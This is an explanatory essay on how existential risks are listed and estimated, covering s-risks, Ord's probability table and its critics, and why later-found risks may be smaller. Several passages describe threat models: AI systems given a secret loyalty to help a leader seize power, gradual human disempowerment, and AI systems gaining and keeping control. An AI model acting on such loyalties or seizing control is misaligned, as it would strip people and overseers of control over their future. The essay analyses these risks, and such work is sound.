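Some writers have worried less about extinction, which would at least end human suffering, than about futures in which suffering multiplies. Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics and the suffering of animals, set out this concern in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* in 2011. Others later shortened the name to "s-risks", meaning outcomes with vastly more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. For example, a civilisation might spread through space and create enormous numbers of conscious beings, perhaps inside computers, without caring how it treated them.

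The idea of "suffering risks" came from people close to existential risk research, and by 2017 it was a regular topic in the field. Sandberg's *Don’t Worry* names it among the main themes from a workshop on existential risk in September 2017. Bostrom had touched on the possibility in 2002, when he wrote that a world shaped by the preferences of one selfish uploaded mind might in the worst case be "worse than worthless", but he did not give it an entry.

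S-risks are defined by their outcome, astronomical suffering, whereas nuclear war and asteroids are causes. A permanent dictatorship or a superintelligence with faulty goals could lead to such suffering, and so might a free society that did not recognise some of its members as conscious. A compiler who added s-risks to a list of causes would therefore count some scenarios twice.

The usual practice of ranking existential risks by probability assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. Someone who thinks a future full of torment is far worse than an empty one might give most attention to an unlikely s-risk. Bostrom noted that his own definition of a bang assumed that existing is not worse than not existing. There is no widely accepted estimate of how likely s-risks are, and Ord's table does not include them.

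### Gradual disempowerment and AI-assisted coups

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the most discussed proposals of 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future little by little, even if no AI turns against its makers. States and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and buy things. If AI takes over more of these roles, states and companies will have less reason to care what people want. Each employer who replaces staff with AI may be acting sensibly, but the combined result could be a society that most people cannot influence.

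In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, consider a faster route to seizing power. Someone who wants to take over a country normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and coups often fail because these people refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do their work would need far fewer people. The systems might be openly loyal to him, or their developers might have given them a secret loyalty.

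Both proposals came from researchers who study the long-term dangers of AI, and both had precedents. Leslie's 1996 entry for computers included the possibility that intelligent machines would replace people. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could set up a lasting world government. Davidson and his colleagues worked out how such a group might succeed with less powerful systems, and what companies and governments could do to prevent it. A coup in one country would be an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers extended their power over the whole world and made it permanent.

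*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists six commonly discussed AI risks, with gradual and sudden loss of control as separate entries. Chin included gradual loss of control partly because researchers increasingly find it credible. He calls the way authors divide up AI risks "fairly subjective". The authors he reviews have used two, three, four or six types to cover much the same risks.

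Neither Kulveit's paper nor Davidson's gives a probability. It is also unclear whether existing estimates for AI include these risks. Ord's figure of 1 in 10 is for AI with the wrong goals, but in gradual disempowerment every system might do exactly what its owner asks. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of permanent disempowerment this century is 3 per cent. If Ord's figure already covers it, the total risk stays the same; otherwise, disempowerment is an additional risk 30 times as large as his estimate for nuclear war.

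### How broad the categories are

Mirror bacteria are the clearest example of how whether a risk counts as new depends on how broadly its category is defined. All four of the main lists include engineered pathogens, and if that means any dangerous microbe that people make, the lists covered mirror bacteria decades before the warning in *Science*. But Bostrom's entry described an altered virus, which a terrorist might release on purpose or well-meaning researchers might make by accident, as in the mousepox case. A reader who took the 2002 list seriously would have expected danger from biology, and even from respectable scientists, but not from bacteria made of reversed molecules, which Bostrom did not mention.

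In a comment on Dickens's essay, Stefan Schubert suggested that there may be few truly unknown risks, because some of Ord's categories are broad enough to cover much of what could happen. He added that people might still have missed particular dangers within those categories, such as new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. The later proposals mostly support his view. Termination shock could go under climate change, mirror bacteria under engineered pandemics, and lasting dictatorship under dystopian scenarios. Coups and gradual disempowerment could go under either dystopian scenarios or AI, though the fit is a little looser. Only simulation shutdown does not clearly fit any category.

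This kind of completeness is easy to achieve, however. A list with just two entries, "natural" and "man-made", would cover almost every risk without being informative.

Dickens tried to draw up a complete taxonomy to see whether the known risks filled it, but gave up after about a dozen categories. One was extinction through "global loss of motivation to reproduce", which resembles the unwillingness to rear children that Leslie listed. This category describes an outcome but not its cause, so no one can judge how likely it is. Dickens concluded that a proper taxonomy would need far more detail and would probably be too large to manage.

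Broad categories are adequate for adding up the total risk, as long as the estimate for each one allows for mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Deciding what to do requires narrower categories, since a ban on creating mirror organisms, for example, would not stop anyone from altering an ordinary virus.

### A tally of the later proposals

| Proposal | Main origin | New category? | Estimated size |
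|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation shutdown | Bostrom, 2002 | Yes | None |
| Termination shock | Climate scientists; Baum and colleagues added societal collapse, 2013 | Not if climate change is broad | None |
| Mirror bacteria | Esvelt and Open Philanthropy, then Adamala and colleagues, 2024 | Not if biological risk is broad | None |
| Lasting dictatorship and locked-in values | Novelists, then Bostrom, Caplan, and MacAskill and Assadi | No | About 1 in 200 per century for dictatorship, from Caplan's guess |
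| Astronomical suffering | Tomasik, 2011 | A new kind of outcome | None widely accepted |
| Gradual disempowerment | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Not if AI risk is broad | None |
| AI-assisted coups | Davidson and colleagues, 2025 | No | None |

Four of the seven came mainly from within the field: simulation shutdown, astronomical suffering, gradual disempowerment and AI-assisted coups. Mirror bacteria and lasting dictatorship came partly from within it, and termination shock came mostly from climate science. The field contributed much less to the early lists, so the claim that compilers inherit their risks is weaker for the later proposals. This is partly because the field has grown. In 2002 hardly anyone studied existential risks for a living, and a biologist or computer scientist who worried about them counted as an outsider. Many of their successors work for organisations that exist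 to study these dangers.

The field has produced far fewer new categories. If the risks are grouped under broad headings, simulation shutdown is the only new cause of catastrophe among the seven, and it was already on the 2002 list. Astronomical suffering is a new kind of outcome. Under narrow headings, nearly all seven would count as new, including the coups, which Bostrom had covered in two sentences.

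Among the later proposals, only lasting dictatorship has a probability estimate that can be compared with Ord's. It falls between his estimates for nuclear war and for engineered pandemics, the second of which he put at 1 in 30. Several researchers think other proposals could be as serious as the leading entries, but they are mostly describing how bad the outcome would be and have not said how likely it is. Because most of the later proposals have no published estimate to compare, they do little to settle whether risks recognised later tend to be smaller.

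## How far a few entries dominate the total

Few of the risks proposed since 2002 have a published probability, but Ord's 2020 book gives one for every line of its main table. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, knew of no other single source nearly as comprehensive. Readers can use the table to calculate how much each entry contributes to the total risk.

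### Ord's estimates added up

Each figure is Ord's estimate of the chance that the cause will bring about an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Dickens reproduces all eleven figures, and the shares in the last column follow from them.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a percentage | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% | 52.7% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 17.6% |
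| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | 10.5% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
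| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 0.0000005% |

The entries add up to about 19 per cent. AI accounts for more than half of that total, and AI and engineered pandemics together account for 70 per cent of it. The two residual entries, "unforeseen" and "other", make up another 28 per cent. The remaining seven, which include nuclear war, climate change and every natural hazard on the list, make up less than 2 per cent. Eliminating all seven would lower the total only from 19.0 to 18.7 per cent, whereas eliminating the risk from AI would lower it to 9 per cent.

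Simple addition slightly overstates the total, because it counts a century with two catastrophes twice. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × …) ≈ 0.18

Ord's own total is about 1 in 6, or 17 per cent. He rounded his figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, so the small difference matters little.

Aird says the "other" entry covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. These five risks share 2 per cent, an average of 0.4 per cent each, which is four times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. Ord must therefore rate at least one of them well above nuclear war, though readers who look only at the entries for specific causes will miss it. Aird guesses that it is dystopia or nanotechnology.

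### Why the total is so lopsided

A few entries dominate the total whenever the entries differ by large factors. If every risk on a long list is half as large as the one above it, the first makes up 50 per cent of the total. If each is a third as large, the first makes up 67 per cent, and if each is a tenth as large, 90 per cent. In that last case, all the entries from the fourth down add up to only a thousandth of the total, however long the list is.

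Ord's largest estimate, for AI, is 100 million times his smallest. It is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war and 100,000 times his estimate for asteroid impacts.

Errors in the large entries change the total far more than errors in the small ones. In the table's caption, which Aird quotes, Ord says that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Tripling his estimate for AI would raise the total by 20 percentage points, while tripling all seven of the small risks would raise it by 0.6 percentage points.

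Putting AI first requires a reason beyond arithmetic. One possible reason appears in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), notes of an interview with Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that Bostrom directed. He thought that even a nuclear war would probably not lead to extinction or permanent collapse, because a nuclear winter becomes less deadly with time, which gives survivors a chance to recover. A dangerous AI would instead become more capable over time.

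The size of an existential risk depends on the chance of a disaster and the chance that the disaster permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The second chance is much larger for AI than for nuclear war. If both a major nuclear war and an AI disaster had a 20 per cent chance of happening, an invented figure, Ord's estimates of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for AI would imply a 1 in 200 chance of permanent ruin after the war and a 1 in 2 chance after the AI disaster.

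The shares also leave out a risk's indirect effects. In a database of published estimates, Aird (2020) quotes a rough guess from an interview with Ord. Ord thought existential risk would fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point if climate change stopped being a problem for the next century, partly because international tensions would ease and governments could cooperate on other things. The upper figure is ten times climate change's own entry and about 5 per cent of the total, though still far below the figure for AI.

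### Whether other estimates show the same pattern

Two earlier sets of estimates also cover several risks. In 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute asked people at a conference how likely each cause was to make humanity extinct before 2100. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) gives "placeholder estimates" of the chance that nine of its twelve risks would have an "infinite impact" in the next hundred years. Its executive summary defines this as the end of all human life or a collapse into great suffering from which civilisation never recovers.

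| Cause | 2008 conference, median | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 5% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% for weapons, 0.5% for an accident | 0.01% | Under "other" |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Climate change | No figure | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
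| Supervolcanoes | No figure | 0.00003% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids | No figure | 0.00013% | 0.0001% |
| Unknown or unforeseen | No figure | 0.1% | 3.3% |

The 2008 figures are less lopsided than Ord's. The encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk* also gives medians of 0.03 per cent for nuclear terrorism and 4 per cent for all wars, which presumably includes the 1 per cent for nuclear war. If nuclear war is counted only once, the medians add up to about 16.6 per cent. AI and nanotechnology weapons each account for 30 per cent of that total, and engineered pandemics for 12 per cent. The respondents rated AI five times as dangerous as nuclear war, while Ord rates it a hundred times as dangerous.

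The survey respondents' median for the overall risk was 19 per cent, which is 2.4 points more than the sum of their medians for the individual risks. The difference is not an estimate of the risks the survey left out, because medians, unlike averages, do not have to add up to the figure for the total.

The top of the list also changed. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for first place in 2008, but in 2020 Ord grouped nanotechnology with four other risks and gave them a combined 2 per cent.

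Pamlin and Armstrong's figures can be even more lopsided than Ord's, but which entry dominates depends on AI, for which they gave only a range, from zero to 10 per cent. The other risks add up to about 0.13 per cent. If the risk from AI is zero, "unknown consequences" makes up 77 per cent of the total. If it is 10 per cent, AI makes up 99 per cent. AI is the largest entry whenever its risk is above 0.1 per cent, which covers nearly all of the range. Pamlin and Armstrong, quoted in Vice, describe the unknown risks as a combination of many that can seem "extremely unlikely in isolation".

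These figures come from Dickens, who gathered them from different parts of the book. Aird records different figures for climate change (0.01 per cent) and synthetic biology (0.0001 per cent), but neither difference would change which entries come first. Pamlin and Armstrong left a more serious gap by declining to give figures for ecological catastrophe, bad global governance and global system collapse. Global system collapse was the only risk that the experts at their workshops added to the list.

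Pamlin and Armstrong agree closely with Ord about asteroids, for which there is good evidence, but Ord's estimates for supervolcanoes and engineered pandemics are more than 300 times theirs. All three sets of estimates put AI first or allow it to be first, but they are poor checks on one another because they all came from the same Oxford institute or people working there. Ord and Armstrong were colleagues, and Pamlin and Armstrong credited Bostrom with a particularly important role in their project. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates.

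Some estimates would put nuclear war first. Aird lists a 2018 model by David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, in which the risk of full-scale nuclear war costs humanity 0.29 per cent of its future potential each year. Over a century this comes to:

1 − (1 − 0.0029)^100 ≈ 0.25

Denkenberger's figure for nuclear war is two and a half times Ord's figure for AI. His model rests partly on a survey he sent to 31 researchers, seven of whom replied, including himself. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent a century. If Denkenberger's figure for nuclear war replaced Ord's, a few entries would still dominate, but nuclear war would be the largest, with 57 per cent of the total to AI's 23 per cent.

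Ord gave no new probabilities in his 2024 update because he thought none of the four risks he reviewed had moved very far. He judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, but together they make up only 1 per cent of his 2020 sum. Pandemics and AI make up about 70 per cent, and for each he saw changes in both directions and no clear overall trend. Covid-19 vaccines had arrived within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years for any vaccine, but British and American spending on preparing for the next pandemic was disappointing. In AI, competition between large companies had made things worse, while governments had begun to take the risk seriously.

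Surveys of AI researchers offer a partial check on Ord's largest entry. Aird records a 2017 survey in which the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, at 5 per cent. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a more recent survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These answers suggest that Ord's estimate is not unusual, but they do not show how the respondents would rate pandemics or nuclear war.

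### Criticisms of the largest estimates

James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, thought its two largest estimates for specific causes were far too high. Aird gives Fodor's figures as 0.05 per cent for AI and 0.0002 per cent for engineered pandemics. Ord's estimate is 200 times as large for AI and about 17,000 times as large for engineered pandemics. Fodor said nobody should take his numbers very seriously, and offered them mainly to show how much he disagreed.

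For pandemics he split the path to extinction into five steps and multiplied their probabilities:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002

The factors are the chances that:

- a pathogen capable of causing human extinction could exist at all
- the technology to make it arrives this century
- somebody makes and releases it
- the public health response fails in every major country
- doctors and scientists fail to find a test, treatment or vaccine in time

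Fodor gave the first probability the lowest value because such a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of humanity, directly or indirectly, to leave fewer than about 7,000 people.

This calculation is about extinction, whereas Ord also counted a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a less deadly disease might cause that. The method is also sensitive to how the estimator divides up the story. Fodor's figure for AI came from four steps:

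0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

These are the chances that people build a sufficiently capable AI, that it gains the power to take over, that it has a reason to, and that it then destroys humanity or keeps control for good. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put his own numbers into the same steps and got about 1 per cent. When he combined the two middle steps, so that many AI systems could seize power together instead of one acting alone, he got about 8 per cent.

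If Fodor is right about both risks and Ord is right about everything else, the sum falls to 5.7 per cent, and the two residual entries, "unforeseen" and "other", make up 94 per cent of it. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage then each pose twice the risk that AI does. This total is also lopsided, but a reader who shares Fodor's doubts would probably want to cut the two residual estimates as well, since Ord's evidence for them is no firmer.

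In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) found no argument in Ord's chapter on pandemics that would support Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Ord describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists and more than a dozen secret laboratories. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how far the programme was from producing a weapon that could change the outcome of a battle. He also points to a thousand-page report on dangerous virus research that the US government commissioned in 2014. Its largest modelled death toll was 80 million, about 1 per cent of humanity.

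Thorstad shows that Ord's book gives too little support for its number, but he does not show that the number is wrong. Ord wrote that he drew on more than he could fit into the chapters, but that does not help readers check the number. One commenter replied to Thorstad that Ord was estimating the risk over a whole century, and that amateur biology may be much more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023.

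Thorstad is equally unconvinced by the estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He says nobody believes that 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would include even one existential catastrophe. The same commenter replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier than Covid-19.

In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism at 0.00019 per cent, according to Aird. That is about 1 in 5,000 per century, or 175 times lower than Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, although Ord's also covers accidents. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who discusses both works, thinks the likelihood of these risks can't be estimated robustly. Replacing Ord's estimate with the lower one would raise AI's share of Ord's total from 53 to 64 per cent.

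Some of Ord's small estimates may be too high as well. Aird suspects that the 1 in 1,000 estimate for other environmental damage is, although he admits he has no real argument for this. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause human extinction, and he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be its main cause. But he also cites Kemp and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that researchers have left the worst cases of climate change "dangerously unexplored".

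### Who publishes estimates

In the conversation that GiveWell recorded, Shulman pointed out another reason for caution. People who believe the risks are large are more likely to write about them, so published estimates will tend to be higher than the typical opinion among everyone who has thought about the subject.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 researchers have considered a risk. Eighty of them put it at 1 in 1,000 and the other 20 at 1 in 10. Half of the more worried group publish their estimates, but only one in twenty of the others do, which gives ten high estimates and four low ones. The median opinion among all 100 is 0.1 per cent, but the median published estimate is 10 per cent.

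This selection effect probably inflates some entries more than others. Astronomers' estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts are close together, so it makes little difference which astronomers publish. Opinions about the risk from AI range from well below 1 per cent to 50 per cent, so the published figure rises much more if worried people are more likely to publish. In that case, AI's share of the total is probably exaggerated as well as the risk itself.

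Surveys avoid part of the problem, because they include people who would never have written a paper. But people who attend a conference on global catastrophic risk are likely to be more worried than most. The choice of average matters too. Aird notes that in July 2019 forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, gave a median chance of 1 per cent that no humans would be alive in 2100. The mean was 8 per cent, because a minority gave much higher answers.

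Ranking the risks creates a further bias, even if every estimator is honest and everybody publishes. Suppose four risks are all really 2 per cent, and each estimate can be up to three times too high or too low. One risk may come out at 6 per cent and another below 1, so the first will seem to dominate when it is no larger than the rest. The top entry in a list of uncertain estimates is the one most likely to owe its position to an error. Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for AI also has more room to be too high than too low, because the true risk could be a hundred times smaller but not a hundred times larger.

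### Dividing AI into several entries

How much the largest entry dominates also depends on where the compiler draws the lines between categories. Aird distinguishes five ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe:

- It does not even try to do what its operators want.
- It tries, but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- It obeys its operators, who want something terrible for everyone else.
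- It pursues what people think they value, which turns out to be wrong.
- It makes the world more dangerous as a side effect, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy.

If Ord's 1 in 10 for AI were split equally among the five, each would have 2 per cent. Engineered pandemics and "unforeseen" risks would replace AI at the top of the table, with equal shares. The largest single share would fall from 53 to 18 per cent of the total, and it would take six entries instead of two to make up 70 per cent. The total danger would be the same. The seven smallest entries would still add up to less than 2 per cent of it, because dividing a large risk does not increase the small ones.

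A compiler who divides one large entry ought to divide the others in the same way. Engineered pandemics could become separate entries for accidents, terrorism and war. The 2008 survey already listed nanotechnology weapons separately from nanotechnology accidents, which is partly why its largest entries have smaller shares.

Aird could not tell how many of the five Ord meant to include in his 1 in 10 estimate. Ord focused on an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentioned a slow transfer of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. If his estimate leaves out any of the five that matter, both the total and AI's share of it should be higher than in his table.

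## Why later entries are expected to be smaller

The entries that dominate most published estimates were already on Leslie's list in 1996. Some people conclude that searchers found the important dangers first, and that any they find from now on will probably matter less.

The full argument is hard to find in print. People who study existential risk have mentioned parts of it in talks and interviews, usually while discussing something else, so the version below is a reconstruction.

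In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord described a "catalog of risks" that people have been building up, many of them found only in the past hundred years. He suggested that somebody plot the risks by date of discovery to see whether we are running out of new ones. His impression was that there were no particular signs of this.

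Shulman gave a related reason for optimism in his 2013 conversation with GiveWell. Many existential risks come with new technologies, and he expected fewer surprises as humanity approached the limit of what technology can do. On that view, new dangers would become rarer but not necessarily smaller.

### The argument in steps

1. Large risks are easier to notice than small ones.
2. Many people have been looking for a long time.
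3. The pool of risks is roughly fixed, so each discovery leaves fewer to find.
4. Therefore the risks that nobody has noticed yet are mostly small.

The best reason to believe the first premise is that many hazards occur far more often in small versions than in large ones. By Willis and colleagues' figures, asteroids that could devastate a city arrive 100,000 times as often as those that could devastate the whole world. Local epidemics are also much more common than global ones. People therefore have many chances to learn about such a hazard before they meet the worst case, and the more often the worst case happens, the more often they are likely to see the lesser ones.

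The second premise also covers people other than the philosophers who compiled the lists. Astronomers, physicists, military planners and novelists were thinking about ways the world could end long before 1996.

The third premise, that the pool of risks is fixed, is fairly safe for natural hazards, because the solar system and the Earth's crust change little in a few centuries. It is much more doubtful for dangers that people create. Bostrom's 2013 overview, *Existential Risk*, describes humanity as introducing "entirely new kinds of existential risk". The first two premises can fail even if the pool is fixed.

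### A worked example

Size-biased discovery is a search in which larger items are more likely to turn up early. Suppose three unknown risks have sizes of 100, 10 and 1, in any unit. People find them one at a time, and each remaining risk's chance of being found next is proportional to its size.

The sizes add up to 111, so the average size of the first find is:

(100/111) × 100 + (10/111) × 10 + (1/111) × 1 ≈ 91

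The second find depends on which risk came first.

| First find | Chance | Average size of the second find |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100/111 | (10/11) × 10 + (1/11) × 1 ≈ 9.2 |
| 10 | 10/111 | (100/101) × 100 + (1/101) × 1 ≈ 99.0 |
| 1 | 1/111 | (100/110) × 100 + (10/110) × 10 ≈ 91.8 |

Weighting each average by its chance gives:

(100 × 9.2 + 10 × 99.0 + 1 × 91.8) ÷ 111 ≈ 18

The three finds always add up to 111, so the third averages 111 − 91 − 18 = 2.

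The second risk found has an average size of 18, well above the middle risk's size of 10, because searchers find the largest risk second about one time in ten. They find all three in descending order of size 82 per cent of the time, and they find the largest last only about once in 580 searches.

One assumption behind these results is that a risk ten times as large is ten times as likely to be found next. If the chance is proportional only to the square root of the risk's size, the averages become 73, 31 and 7, a gentler decline. If size has no effect on the chance, all three averages are 37, and the order of discovery gives no information about the size of the risks that remain.

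The other assumption is that the risks differ greatly in size. If their sizes were 40, 37 and 34, the expected size of each discovery would be about 37, even if larger risks were easier to notice. Ord's estimates suggest that real risks differ by far more.

### What happened when astronomers looked for asteroids

Near-Earth asteroids are a real example of size-biased discovery. An asteroid ten times as wide as another reflects about a hundred times as much sunlight, so telescopes can detect it from much farther away.

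Ord said in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *How can we save the world?* (2021) that astronomers had effectively scanned 99 per cent or more of the sky for asteroids about ten kilometres across, and that none of those they found would hit the Earth in the next hundred years. He said they also knew the paths of about 95 per cent of asteroids more than one kilometre across. The first figure is a share of the sky and the second a share of the asteroids, but they fit the expected pattern that the search is closer to complete for larger asteroids.

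The search also greatly reduced the estimated risk. Ord put the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth at about one in a million in a typical century, but only about 1 in 150 million in the coming one. The estimate fell because astronomers learned that the large asteroids they had found were not on course to hit Earth. The remaining risk comes mostly from the chance that there is an undiscovered one where telescopes have trouble looking, such as behind the Sun.

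The size of an existential risk depends on both the damage an event would do and the chance that it happens. Asteroid surveys tend to find the most damaging asteroids first because larger asteroids are usually brighter. But brightness has nothing to do with whether an asteroid is heading for the Earth, so astronomers have to work out each orbit to learn whether it will hit. A danger could therefore be a large risk without being conspicuous, and so be found late.

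Astronomers also know how much sky they have left to search, but nobody knows what share of the possible dangers people have considered, because there is no agreed map of them. Avin and colleagues tried to make one with their grid, but they left most of its cells for other specialists to explore.

Shulman told GiveWell that efforts to get government funding for the search for asteroids had been highly successful, partly because the money could expand search methods that already worked, and partly because a badly designed policy would not make an asteroid impact more likely. A government paying to search for unknown dangers would have no such method to expand.

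### Why some large risks are hard to notice

Natural hazards provide a small test of the argument because the set of them changes so little. The table lists them in order of discovery, as Ord suggested, with his risk estimates for the next hundred years.

| Hazard | When people identified it | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disease | Known from experience | 1 in 10,000 |
| Comet and asteroid impacts | 1694, for comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
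| Supervolcanoes | Early 1970s | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosions | 1974, for supernovae | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The estimates mostly fall as the dates get later, except for supervolcanoes. This only weakly supports the argument, because estimates in random order would come this close to descending order a quarter of the time. Disease is also an awkward case, since air travel and other human activity have changed the risk, and Ord does not class it with the purely natural risks. Dickens argues that the man-made risks might reverse the pattern.

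Supervolcanoes are the one exception to the pattern. Geologists recognised them nearly three centuries after Halley worried about comets, but Ord rates them the larger risk. A supervolcano leaves a sunken basin called a caldera instead of building a tall cone, and a caldera like the one at Yellowstone is easy to overlook even from inside it. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Ord on Clearer Thinking, was surprised to hear that volcanoes were the larger risk, because people usually think of asteroids first.

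Asteroids, by contrast, leave craters and other evidence. According to *Summary of The Precipice*, an online summary of Ord's book, the impact 66 million years ago burned everything within 1,000 kilometres and wiped out every land vertebrate heavier than five kilograms. Ord points out that if every asteroid that hit the Earth destroyed it, we could never have seen a crater here, but we could still work out the danger by counting craters on the Moon.

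A hazard can also be very easy to notice but hardly dangerous. During the Cold War the United States built satellites to detect the flash of gamma rays from a Soviet nuclear test. The detectors kept going off, and their operators realised that the rays could not be coming from the Earth. They had discovered gamma-ray bursts, which happen in other galaxies. Wiblin and colleagues mention one that reached us in 2008 from about 10 billion light years away and was still bright enough to see with the naked eye. Ord puts the chance of a burst close enough to cause trouble in the next century at roughly 1 in 50 million.

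People noticed gamma-ray bursts because they were bright and because a detector that could pick them up was already in orbit for another purpose. Neither reason has much to do with how likely a burst is to end humanity.

No one could survive vacuum decay, so our past would show no sign of it however often it happened elsewhere. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark still found a way to put an upper limit on the risk, which Ord explained with round numbers. If such a disaster had an even chance of happening in every million years, life that took an extra 100 million years to evolve would have only a 1 in 2^100 chance of surviving the delay. Almost all observers would therefore live near the earliest date possible. If equally habitable planets formed long before the Earth did, our late arrival is strong evidence that these disasters are rare.

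This is reassuring about vacuum decay, which Ord gave only about a sentence in his book. But physicists thought of it because their theories allowed it, without having to observe anything first, so it didn't enter the literature because of the size of the risk.

Dangers from new technology are often hard to see because they have no smaller precedent. Before 1945, there were no minor nuclear explosions to learn from. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), a conference interview, Ord said that only two people had any idea of a nuclear bomb in 1935, and nobody had in 1930. Expertise did not always help. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told colleagues that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and within four years he was in charge of the first reactor.

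Nuclear winter is a more serious difficulty for the first premise, because people were already looking for such dangers before it was discovered. In 1975 an expert panel examined how nuclear war would affect the climate and missed the importance of smoke. Ord concludes that for more than 30 years the superpowers could have started a war without knowing about one of its worst effects. Yet this discovery would not appear as a late entry on any list, because it added a new mechanism to an existing entry, nuclear war.

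Ord found a possible gap of the same sort when he read about climate change. He wanted to tell readers not to worry about the runaway greenhouse that Bostrom had listed, and he read in a *Nature* paper that it could not happen however much carbon dioxide people released. He then learned of a "moist greenhouse", which is slightly less extreme but could add about 40°C. Scientists think this is also unlikely, but they are less sure, and it might be possible according to some models. Ord considered it "for all intents and purposes, identical" to what the paper had ruled out, but someone who read only that paper would have thought there was nothing left to investigate.

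Someone may also notice a danger that nobody else takes seriously. Ord told EA Global that a few people discussed artificial intelligence and man-made pandemics very early, but that it might have been hard at the time to distinguish their warnings from the noise. Butler's 1863 letter about machines looks far-sighted now, but newspaper readers that year had no obvious reason to pick it out from all the other predictions. It would be a stretch to say the world had noticed the risk.

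In Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, Shulman argues that government institutions often prepare badly for unprecedented events, partly because the evidence is thin and partly because people in them tend to conform. His example of successful preparation is the American programme to track asteroids and comets, which are hazards with plenty of precedents.

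### How thorough the search has been

Even if large risks are easier to notice, a short search will miss many of them. Take the same three risks, of sizes 100, 10 and 1, and suppose that one unit of searching gives an even chance of finding the largest. A risk a tenth as large then takes ten times as much searching for the same chance. The average total left unfound is:

- after one unit: 100 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.933 + 1 × 0.993 ≈ 60
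- after ten units: 100 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.933 ≈ 6

After one unit of searching, more than half of the danger is still undiscovered, and most of it comes from the chance that searchers have missed the biggest risk. After ten units, only about 5 per cent is left. The argument is therefore much stronger if the real search resembles the second case.

*How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan 2020, also published in The Wire Science) argues that the idea of human extinction did not exist until a few centuries ago. Earlier generations feared plagues and floods, but people who did not think humanity could go extinct would hardly have looked for ways it might happen, so the search is certainly not thousands of years old.

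Deliberate research on existential risks is recent, and for years very few people did it. In 2013, more than a decade after Bostrom's first paper on the subject, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had a budget of $1.1 million and the equivalent of 12 full-time employees, according to GiveWell. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had one employee, whom it shared with the Oxford institute. The Soviet biological weapons programme had 9,000 scientists, 750 times the Oxford institute's staff.

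Not all 12 were free to look for new dangers, either. Shulman said that grants often required the institute to shift its work towards the funders' interests, and that repeatedly applying for them took up staff time.

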